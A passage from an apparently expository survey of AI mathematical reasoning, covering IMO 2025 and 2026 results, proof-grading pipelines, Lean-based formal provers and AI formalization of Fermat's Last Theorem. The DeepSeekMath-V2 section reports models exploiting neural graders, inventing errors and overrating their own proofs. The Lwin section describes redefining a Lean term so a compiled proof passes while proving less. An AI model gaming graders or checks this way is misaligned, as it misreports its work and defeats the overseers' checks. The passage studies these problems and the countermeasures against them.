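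*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) includes a proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro that handles the last case by listing the ways to pair up the four remaining dots and finding a line that isn't sunny in each pairing. The proof is correct but misses the shortcut. Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal models had a similar weakness, as they took paragraphs of algebra to remove a side line, which Chen's solution does in one sentence. Burnham suspects that the models can't picture the smaller triangle and have to use symbols instead.

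Problem 3 suited them better. It concerns functions *f* from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers such that, for every *a* and *b*:

*f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*)

The problem asks for the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is never more than *c* times *n*. Since the rule holds for all *a* and *b*, one can set both to *n*, which shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n*. Trying prime numbers then shows that either *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*, or *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime *p*.

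OpenAI's model continued from the second possibility. Suppose an odd prime *r* divides some value *f*(*n*). Substituting *a* = *n* and *b* = *r*, and using *f*(*r*) = 1, shows that *f*(*n*) divides *r*^*n* − 1, so *r* must divide it too. But *r* divides *r*^*n*, so it would also have to divide 1, which is impossible. Every value of *f* is therefore a power of 2. Further substitutions show that *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*, and an example that reaches 4*n* gives the answer, *c* = 4.

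A good student would use the same logic but word it differently. The model ends this step with "impossible. So cannot. So indeed". Burnham describes the problem as one you can solve by doing the obvious thing, which seems fair, and he thinks the same is true of most of the five.

### How close public models were

Burnham also argued that models anyone could use were already close to this level. The evidence came from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions soon after they take place. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded proofs much as Petrov and colleagues had on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four answers to each problem and two independent judges.

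For the IMO, MathArena gave the models extra help by selecting each of a model's four answers from 32 attempts, in a knockout tournament judged by the model itself. The best models still scored just under 40%. The table compares these scores with the same models' averages on four contests that require only final answers.

| Model | Answer-only contests | IMO 2025 | Equivalent IMO points (of 42) |
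|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 38.1% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 31.6% | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 90% | 21.4% | 9 |

Bronze required 19 points, so none of the models would have won a medal. Grok 4 did almost as well as GPT-5 on final answers alone, but earned little more than half as many points for proofs. GPT-5 came out after the contest, and its training data may have included solutions.

Some attempts were better than the averages suggest. Epoch AI reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of its four answers and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. MathArena considered the remaining errors on those two problems relatively minor. No public model solved problem 1, despite its low difficulty rating.

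These scores support Burnham's view of what models could sometimes do, but they also show that the gold-medal models were much more reliable. Each submitted one solution per problem, and all five were complete. Burnham accepts that this was a real accomplishment and thinks it matters outside mathematics, because people in many fields can recognise good work that no program can check. The gold-medal models were also much faster than AlphaProof, which took two to three days per problem, though this may be partly because the problems were easier.

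### Getting five solutions from public models

Huang and Yang showed that much of this reliability was available without further training. They had a public model write a solution, criticise it and correct it, using detailed instructions and no tools:

1. The model writes a solution. The instructions demand rigour and tell it to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
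3. The same model, now instructed to act as a strict examiner, lists every problem it finds. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from steps that need more justification.
4. It can then reread the list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The procedure accepts a solution that passes the examination five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

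Splitting up the work helps because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request. Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first draft, and that most first drafts were poor. Each later step gives the model another 32,768 tokens.

Repeated checks also catch errors that a single check would miss. If each check independently misses a particular error 30% of the time, five checks will all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. In practice the checks are not fully independent, since a model that can't identify why a step is wrong may miss the error every time.

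With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved problems 1 to 5. Early runs with Gemini included hints for problem 1 (use induction) and problem 2 (use coordinates). Huang and Yang later obtained solutions without the hints, using more computation. All three models failed on problem 6. Gemini's answer was the simple 4,048-tile arrangement, with a flawed proof that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. The proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in the rows it crosses, when a tile can be to the left of one and to the right of another.

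The IMO result has some weaknesses. Huang and Yang ran the procedure as many times as it took to get a solution, and Burnham noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified their first results. MathArena later produced stronger evidence by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out. This setup scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants. Gemini on its own scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd.

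### Training a model to grade and write proofs

OpenAI and Google did not explain how they rewarded proofs during training. DeepSeek published a method in November 2025, along with a model that uses it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs, a second to check the grader's criticisms, and a third to write proofs and assess them accurately. This was a change for DeepSeek, which had avoided using neural networks to grade R1's reasoning because models learned to exploit such graders.

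The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts gave a sample of the proofs 1 for a complete and rigorous argument, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader then learned to write a list of faults and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave *s* and the grader predicted *s*′, its reward was:

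1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A correct prediction therefore earned 1, and one off by half a point earned 0.5. The grader also had to use a fixed format.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the grader can earn the full reward by predicting 0 and inventing an error, even if it missed the real one. To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a second grader, called a meta-verifier, trained on expert ratings of the first grader's reports to judge whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second grader produced those ratings, so the increase partly reflects how well the first grader learned to get high ratings from the second.

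The proof-writing model had a different problem. It could fix faults that the grader pointed out, but when it assessed its own proof it tended to call the proof correct, even when the grader could easily find a flaw. DeepSeek therefore made it write an assessment after every proof and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76*s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the grader's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the model gave itself, and *m* is the second grader's rating of the self-assessment. The table shows the highest reward possible in each case, with *m* equal to 1.

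| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model with a hopeless proof does better by reporting that it is hopeless, but it gains much more by fixing the proof. The rule requires much less certainty than a mathematician would usually want before calling something a theorem. If the only possibilities are a perfect proof and a worthless one, then, leaving *m* aside, the model's best choice is to claim full marks whenever it estimates that a perfect proof is more likely than not.

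As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the grader needed new training examples to keep up. Marking them by hand would have been slow, so the team automated it. The grader examined each new proof many times, and the second grader checked every fault it reported. If enough of the reports with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If none of the reported faults held up, it received a perfect score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with expert judgment. The process fails when the grader misses an error every time, because the faulty proof then enters the training data with a perfect score.

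On the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the reports from these checks, one at a time, and writes a new version from each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. It runs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Experts graded the best proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems solved completely | Score |
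|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The first two are gold-medal scores, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. But solutions to all three contests had been online for months before DeepSeek released the model, so they may have been in its training data, which makes the scores weaker evidence than results on a new exam. The model again failed to solve IMO problem 6. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

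DeepSeek's method partly addresses Hubert and colleagues' objection to model graders, because its grader needs no reference proof and so can at least examine an attempt at an open problem. The grader can still misjudge a proof, which Lean's kernel almost never does. Formal systems from ByteDance and Harmonic also solved five problems at the 2025 IMO, so training without a formal checker had caught up with training that used one, at least on problems of this difficulty.

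AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics had made it seem that progress depended on how easily people could translate a subject into Lean. A year later, models were improving quickly without Lean, using graders trained on expert judgement. This method still relied on mathematicians agreeing about what counts as a valid proof, which gave the graders a consistent standard to learn.

### Perfect scores in 2026

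AI systems reached full marks at the next Olympiad, in July 2026. Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026), an AFP news agency report, says that two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company RedNote, announced perfect scores of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Once the students had sat the exam, the companies received the problems and had to submit their answers by a deadline.

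RedNote said the rules barred human intervention during the test and that its solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The company also said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the official process, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's model, dots-note-3.0, was still a test version and was the lightest of three in its family. Huawei's system is called Celia.

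Burnham's objection to the 2025 results is much weaker here. The systems solved every problem, so a set of easy problems with one impossible exception can't explain their score. The exam was also difficult for strong students. The United States finished second, with two perfect scores, but the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* shows that the six US team members lost 14 points on problem 2, 15 on problem 3 and 12 on problem 6. The gold cutoff fell from 35 points to 29.

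Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that each also scored the maximum 42 points. With so many perfect scores, IMO results can no longer be used to rank these systems or measure their further improvement.

A gold-medal score can now cost very little. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points for about 12 cents of computing. Claude Fable 5 cost about $17, roughly 140 times as much. DeepSeek's score was only one point above the gold boundary and came from a single run, so another attempt could easily have ended in silver.

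## 2025: formal provers after AlphaProof

AlphaProof earned its silver-medal score in July 2024 by searching for proofs one Lean tactic at a time. During 2025, most developers of formal provers switched to a design in which a reasoning model works through the problem in ordinary language, writes a complete Lean proof, and uses Lean's error messages to revise it until Lean accepts it. Some developers combined this with tree search. By the end of the year, formal provers had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and all twelve from the December Putnam competition.

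### From single tactics to whole proofs

A prover that works tactic by tactic is given the exact goals that remain after each step. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) points out that a model writing the whole proof at once has to keep track of these goals itself, which makes the task harder. But it can also plan the whole argument, and *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) argues that working line by line is often too fine-grained for high-level reasoning. Whole-proof writing is also easier to set up, because any strong language model can attempt it without special search software.

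*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) compared the leading provers of early 2025 on miniF2F, the high-school benchmark. The best tree-search system, BFS-Prover, solved 70.8% of the problems. The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, which reasons at length before it writes a whole proof, solved 88.9% with 8,192 attempts per problem. It has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as BFS-Prover's 7 billion. But size explains only part of the gap, since a 7-billion-parameter version, trained partly on the large model's output, solved 82.0%.

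Reasoning before writing the proof helped even more on PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems translated into Lean. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the large DeepSeek model solved 49 problems with this reasoning and 16 without it.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Long proofs are easier to find in pieces, so Ren and colleagues trained their model to divide problems up. They had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, outline a proof and state each intermediate claim in Lean, with `sorry` as a placeholder for the claim's proof. A small prover then tried to prove the claims in order and could assume the earlier ones. When it proved them all, the team joined the pieces into a full proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They trained the final model on a few hundred of these examples before reinforcement learning, in which a proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and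 0 otherwise. Early in reinforcement learning, the team also penalised proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan.

A small example shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the task is to prove that 24 divides *p*² − 1 for every prime *p* greater than 3. A model might propose this outline, where `∣` means "divides" and `p % 2 = 1` means that *p* is odd:

```
lemma eight (p : ℕ) (h : p % 2 = 1) : 8 ∣ p^2 - 1 := by sorry
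lemma three (p : ℕ) (h : p.Prime) : 3 ∣ p^2 - 1 := by sorry
theorem main (p : ℕ) (h : p.Prime) (h3 : 3 < p) : 24 ∣ p^2 - 1 := by sorry
```

The theorem follows from the two lemmas, because a number divisible by both 8 and 3 is divisible by 24. The lemma `eight` is true because if *p* = 2*k* + 1, then *p*² − 1 = 4*k*(*k* + 1), and either *k* or *k* + 1 is even.

The lemma `three` is false, because when *p* is 3, *p*² − 1 is 8, which is not divisible by 3. A prover that only looks for proofs could use its whole budget on this lemma. One that also tries to disprove it will soon find the counterexample, and the model can then restate the lemma assuming that *p* is not 3. The new version is true, since *p* leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and its square leaves 1 in both cases. The theorem covers only primes above 3, so the restated lemma still applies, and the prover keeps its proof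 of `eight`.

A reader could easily miss this mistake in a prose proof, because the theorem is true and the false lemma implies it. In Lean, the `sorry` remains until someone repairs the lemma.

Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) report in *MerLean-Prover* that, while their system was proving a theorem of Burnside's in group theory, one of its checks found that a lemma was false because it lacked a necessary assumption. The system rewrote the lemma and split several other hard steps. Its plan grew from 6 statements to 32 before the proof was complete.

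### Learning from Lean's error messages

In the summer of 2025, a Princeton-led team released Goedel-Prover-V2, which specialises in repairing failed proofs. Lin, Tang and colleagues (*Goedel-Prover-V2*, 2025) trained it in equal proportion on writing proofs from scratch and on correcting failed proofs using Lean's error messages. In normal use it makes up to two corrections per attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, the corrections raised its miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4% and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57.

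When Lin and colleagues let the model revise without seeing the error messages, its performance fell significantly. This suggests that the gain did not come only from the extra computation in these longer attempts. With up to five corrections per attempt and more room for reasoning, the model solved 92.7% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, slightly more than it solved in 8,192 attempts without corrections.

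Failed proofs also supplied training problems. Lin and colleagues extracted the goals that an attempt had left unproved, which were often easier than the original problem, and added each goal and its negation to the training set. They found that the model's attempts became too similar late in training, which made it more likely to succeed on its first try but less likely to succeed at least once in 32 tries. Averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from restored some variety.

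Lean's messages can provide more detailed training feedback than pass or fail. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, scored each tactic in a failed proof by whether it came before the first error. For one 7-billion-parameter prover, this raised the miniF2F score from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts, but made no real difference on a set of undergraduate problems.

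### Stored lemmas and informal plans

Seed-Prover states and proves lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a failed attempt may still produce useful lemmas. The system keeps proved lemmas in a shared pool for later attempts to use.

It has three settings for problems of different difficulty. The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts and allows 8 to 16 revisions of each, which takes one or two hours. This was enough to solve problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, which had taken 8,192 attempts without revision. The medium setting adds separate rounds of work on lemmas that are blocking the proof.

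In the heavy setting, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, it might guess that the function always increases or never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each guess, and after several days it has a few thousand proved facts, or lemmas. It then selects a few hundred of them to use in another attempt at the problem. The ByteDance team found that lemmas the system had rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones.

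Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, uses an informal plan but still builds its formal proofs by tree search. The Harmonic Team (2025), in *Aristotle*, describes this procedure:

1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. It rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects any that Lean can't read.
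4. The tree search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem remains unproved, the model revises the plan, keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones.

The search can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which helps it abandon false lemmas. The model reasons before each action and writes comments in ordinary language among its tactics. Harmonic had to force it to write these comments early in training, but later it wrote them almost everywhere because reinforcement learning favoured them, which is good evidence that the informal reasoning helped the formal search.

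Apple's Hilbert also combines a general-purpose model with a specialised prover. The version that *LEAP* (2026) used as a comparison paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2.

### Formal proofs at the 2025 IMO

ByteDance entered the 2025 IMO by official invitation and had to submit its proofs by 18 July. Experts translated the problems into Lean, and a language model suggested an answer when a problem required one.

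| Problem | How ByteDance's systems solved it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy setting, after the deadline |
| 2 | Separate geometry system, in 2 seconds |
| 3 | Heavy setting |
| 4 | Heavy setting |
| 5 | Medium setting |
| 6 | Not solved |

Four complete solutions were worth 28 points, the minimum for silver. Harmonic and others credit ByteDance with a gold-medal score, but that score includes the late proof of problem 1. Some of the searches ran for days, while OpenAI's and Google's language models worked within the students' time limit.

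Aristotle also solved problems 1 to 5. Harmonic ran many copies of the system in parallel, using a model with more than 200 billion parameters, and retrained it on its own attempts at each problem, much as AlphaProof had done. People translated the problems into Lean, but not the lemmas. Because Harmonic published the proofs and anyone can check them in Lean, the lack of an official marker matters less than it would for proofs written in prose.

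Problem 1, about lines that cover a triangle of dots, was awkward for the formal systems too. A human solution can rely on the obvious fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, but that fact is cumbersome to state and justify in Lean. Aristotle instead found an algebraic proof that used permutations. On problem 5, a game for two players, it defined a helpful function that isn't in the problem statement.

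### AxiomProver at the Putnam competition

AxiomProver, built by Axiom Math, wrote Lean proofs of all twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam. The best student scored 110 out of 120. Li and colleagues reproduce AxiomProver's running times alongside those of other systems.

| System | Problems solved | Time on A5, the slowest problem | Total time, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | Not solved | |
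| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | Not solved | |
| AxiomProver | 12 | 8.6 hours | 43 hours |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 34 hours | 65 hours |
| MerLean-Prover | 12 | 3.9 hours | 13 hours |

AxiomProver solved seven of the problems in three hours or less each, but students get three hours for a sitting of six problems. Problems A5 and B6 each took AxiomProver more than eight hours. Its result therefore shows that formal provers could handle a whole undergraduate contest, but not that they could do so within the contest's time limits.

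MerLean-Prover's faster times are weaker evidence of progress in proving new theorems, because it used Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model that may have seen solutions during training. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test with GPT-5.2, which predates the problems or their published solutions. Using their simple system for connecting a language model to Lean, also called h1, GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems for $565 in total. Problem A5 cost $82, while Numina's team had given it a budget of $1,000 and a special procedure.

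### From 8 PutnamBench problems to all 672

The following table traces scores on the two main benchmarks. Attempts are per problem, and costs are averages per problem.

| Date | System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) | 67.6% (25,600 attempts) | 8 of 644 (3,200 attempts) |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) | 49 of 658 (1,024 attempts) |
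| Summer 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 92.6% (1,024 attempts, with corrections) | 86 of 644 (184 attempts, with corrections) |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% (medium setting) | 331 of 657 (medium setting) |
| 2026 | Aleph Prover | | 672 of 672 (about $74) |
| October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.5 | | 672 of 672 (about $18) |
| October 2026 | FORALL-LEAN-AGENT with Claude Opus 5 | | 672 of 672 ($4.72) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. PutnamBench grew from 644 to 672 problems, and DeepSeek skipped a few that didn't work with its version of Lean. Different teams also corrected different faulty statements in miniF2F. These differences change the scores by a few percentage points at most, so they can't explain a rise from 8 solved problems to 672.

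Differences in computation are more serious. Lin and colleagues suspected that Seed-Prover had used far more of it than their own model. The number of attempts is a poor measure of computation, because a single attempt can now include dozens of revisions. Moalla and colleagues therefore compare systems by cost, including the cost of failed attempts.

The Putnam problems are also old enough for solutions to have been online for years. When a problem asks for an answer, the version that FORALL-LEAN-AGENT solved includes it, so the system only has to write the proof. A full score on PutnamBench is therefore weak evidence of how well a prover would do on unfamiliar mathematics.

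The 2026 IMO is a better test because its problems were new. h1 proved all six in Lean for about $8 each, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that predates the contest. Axiom Math had translated the problems into Lean, and AxiomProver also solved all six. Two years earlier, AlphaProof had needed days for each solution and failed on combinatorics.

Provers had already improved at combinatorics by mid-2025, when Seed-Prover solved 7 of 14 past IMO combinatorics problems. That is a small sample, but AlphaProof had solved only about 20% of a larger one. Seed-Prover did better in algebra, where it solved 72 of 85 problems. Provers still have room to improve on more advanced mathematics. Moalla and colleagues report a best result of 14 out of 23 on FormalQualBench, a set of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

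### Smaller models and simpler systems

Small models have caught up with much larger ones from a year earlier. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 86.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Part of this efficiency came from larger models, because Goedel-Prover-V2 generated many of the proofs in the training data.

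The small models are also less capable than their miniF2F scores suggest. The largest Pythagoras model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 93.0% of miniF2F but only 13.8% of PutnamBench (93 of 672 problems). When Leang and colleagues altered the miniF2F problems, every prover they tested did worse. The provers may have partly learned the original problems, though some of the alterations made a statement more general and perhaps harder.

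Tree search now takes less computation too. Kripner and Straka rebuilt an AlphaProof-style system with less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts, far below AlphaProof's 96% or more. They argue that it is too early to call search obsolete because nobody has yet compared small search-based provers with large language models at equal computation.

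The strongest results in 2026 came from general-purpose models with access to Lean. In h1, the model edits a Lean file, sees errors after every edit, and can search Mathlib or test a fragment of proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the check fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. h1 does not prescribe a strategy, such as splitting the theorem into lemmas.

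Moalla and colleagues compared this loop with Goedel-Architect, which plans a network of lemmas and assigns an agent to each. Both used the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash. h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems at $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which had up to four attempts and informal proofs to start from, solved 597 at $1.47 per problem.

MerLean-Prover, by contrast, does prescribe a strategy, and Li and colleagues think the software around the model is a central factor in success. Results on FormalQualBench give this some support. With Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean-Prover solved ten theorems and h1 solved nine. But h1 cost $44 per solved theorem, compared with $118 for MerLean-Prover. h1 also solved 13 theorems after an upgrade to Opus 4.8, so at least on these tests, a better model helped more than a better strategy.

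Good access to Lean still matters a lot. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69.

Routine lemmas now cost very little to prove. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 52 lemmas from standard university topics. Each model proved at least 45, at a cost of 4 to 53 cents per proved lemma.

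### Why the methods converged, and what Lean still adds

Formal and natural-language systems became more alike because formal provers lacked the language models' large supply of mathematics to learn from, and language models lacked the provers' reliable checker. Harmonic's team noticed that it and ByteDance had independently combined planning in ordinary language with reinforcement learning on Lean's proof checks. Once general-purpose models learned to write Lean well, the same model could write a proof in prose or in Lean, so a separate formal prover became less necessary.

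Lean remains useful because good prose proofs can still contain errors that are hard to see. In one informal proof for problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, Aristotle's model confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases at every step. The main idea was sound, and the system repaired the argument while writing it in Lean. Harmonic, which sells formal proving, argues that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as finding one, and this example supports that claim.

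Lean can also expose false statements. Aristotle found four incorrect exercises in Terence Tao's Lean textbook on analysis and gave a counterexample to each. h1 disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem, which revealed that the translation lacked an assumption.

A proof that compiles may still prove the wrong thing. Lwin (2026) gives an example in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. In Mathlib, `IsGreatest` means that a number belongs to a set and that no member of the set is larger. If a file redefines the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set, a theorem about the greatest member looks unchanged but becomes much easier to prove. Lwin's system therefore checks for redefinitions and has a fresh copy of the model review every proof that compiles. On PutnamBench, the reviewer accepted 662 proofs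 on the first review and the other 10 after a second review.

Formal proof still takes extra work. The ByteDance team found that some of the hardest miniF2F problems for Seed-Prover were fairly easy to prove in prose but awkward in Lean, for example because they required counting the roots of an equation.

Formal checking matters to the compression argument mainly because it saves mathematicians time. If AI writes proofs much faster than mathematicians can referee them, refereeing becomes the bottleneck. With a formal proof, Lean checks the steps, so mathematicians can concentrate on whether the definitions and theorem statement express the intended mathematics.

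## Turning research mathematics into computer-checked proofs

Before Lean can check a piece of research mathematics, someone has to write it in Lean. People used to do this by hand, and the work was so slow that few attempted long proofs. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In 2026, AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is widely considered the longest people have ever written.

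### Why research is harder to formalize than a contest problem

Mathlib already has most of the concepts that contest problems need, but a research theorem may involve some that nobody has defined in Lean. *The state of finite simple groups* (Wu, 2024) lists what Mathlib had on that subject in November 2024. Mathlib included the alternating groups, and it defined the "classical" groups without proving that they are simple. Wu couldn't find any of the exceptional groups. Anyone formalizing the classification of finite simple groups would have had to define many of the groups first.

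Some of these gaps remain. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard gives this example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

Research proofs also depend on long chains of earlier results. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, but it uses theorems from many other papers, which in turn use others. An author can cite these in a journal, but whoever formalizes the paper in Lean must also formalize every cited result that the library lacks.

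Finally, printed proofs have gaps. Most are harmless steps that an expert can fill in, but some are serious. Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic, a reviewer's question two months into the checking exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor. Group theorists announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one gap stayed open until a 1,221-page work filled it in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Lean stops at every gap, so the person formalizing the proof has to deal with even the trivial ones.

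### Blueprints

Large human projects divide the work with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical prose that breaks the proof into small lemmas. It records which lemmas each step uses and links every entry to its Lean version. The work usually goes like this:

1. An expert writes the blueprint, filling in steps that the original paper skips.
2. Contributors write the definitions and lemma statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
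3. Volunteers pick lemmas and prove them, assuming the lemmas that come earlier.
4. A diagram of the dependencies shows which entries have proofs, so newcomers can see what is left.

The method lets someone prove one lemma without understanding the rest of the argument. Asher and colleagues trace it to the Kepler project, whose team developed the blueprint and the formal proof together.

Formalizing a new proof can be fast. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved a case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and Tao and a group of volunteers formalized the proof in about three weeks. The theorem concerns a set *A* of equal-length strings of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position without carrying. Adding every pair of strings in *A* usually gives a much larger set. The four mathematicians proved that if the new set is at most *K* times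 as large as *A*, then at most 2*K*¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than *A* will cover *A*. This means that a set that grows little under addition must have a lot of structure. Formalizing the proof required adding basic facts about entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to Mathlib. But the proof was short and fairly self-contained, and one of the four was available to write the blueprint.

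Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, used Lean to settle new questions. The project took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for each ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second, which made about 22 million questions. One is whether *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x* implies (*x* ∘ *y*) ∘ *z* = *x* ∘ (*y* ∘ *z*). It doesn't, and rock, paper, scissors is a counterexample. If *x* ∘ *y* is whichever of the two wins, their order makes no difference, so the first law holds. But (rock ∘ paper) ∘ scissors is scissors, while rock ∘ (paper ∘ scissors) is rock. Automated provers and searches for small counterexamples settled most of the questions, and people worked on the hard ones. Because Lean checked every contribution, the organisers could accept proofs from strangers and programs without trusting either. The collaboration finished in the spring of 2025.

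Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem was much more ambitious. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard began the project at Imperial College London in 2024 with a five-year grant. The first phase aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, yet its blueprint runs to 86 pages. Buzzard later doubted that five years would be enough.

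### Gauss, prime numbers and sphere packing

In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used its AI agent Gauss to formalize the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary prime number theorem says that there are roughly *x*/ln *x* primes below a large number *x*. The strong version gives a more accurate estimate and a bound on its error. Gauss wrote the Lean code, but people gave it further guidance whenever it got stuck, so Hales calls the result a "quasi-autoformalization".

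Hales drops the "quasi" when describing Math Inc.'s next major result. In March 2026, the company announced a complete formal proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing one for 8 dimensions. The mathematics came from people, because Gauss followed the published proof by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators. The two proofs are closely related, so much of the first formalization probably helped with the second. The code for 24 dimensions ran to about 500,000 lines before pruning cut it to about 200,000, so line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics an AI has formalized.

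### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

On 7 August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. They finished on 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run day by day.

The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. Exponents 3 and 4 have old, separate proofs, so it is enough to rule out a solution *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* = *cᵖ* for primes *p* of at least 5. The argument assumes that such a solution exists and derives a contradiction:

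1. The numbers in the solution define a special curve, called a Frey curve.
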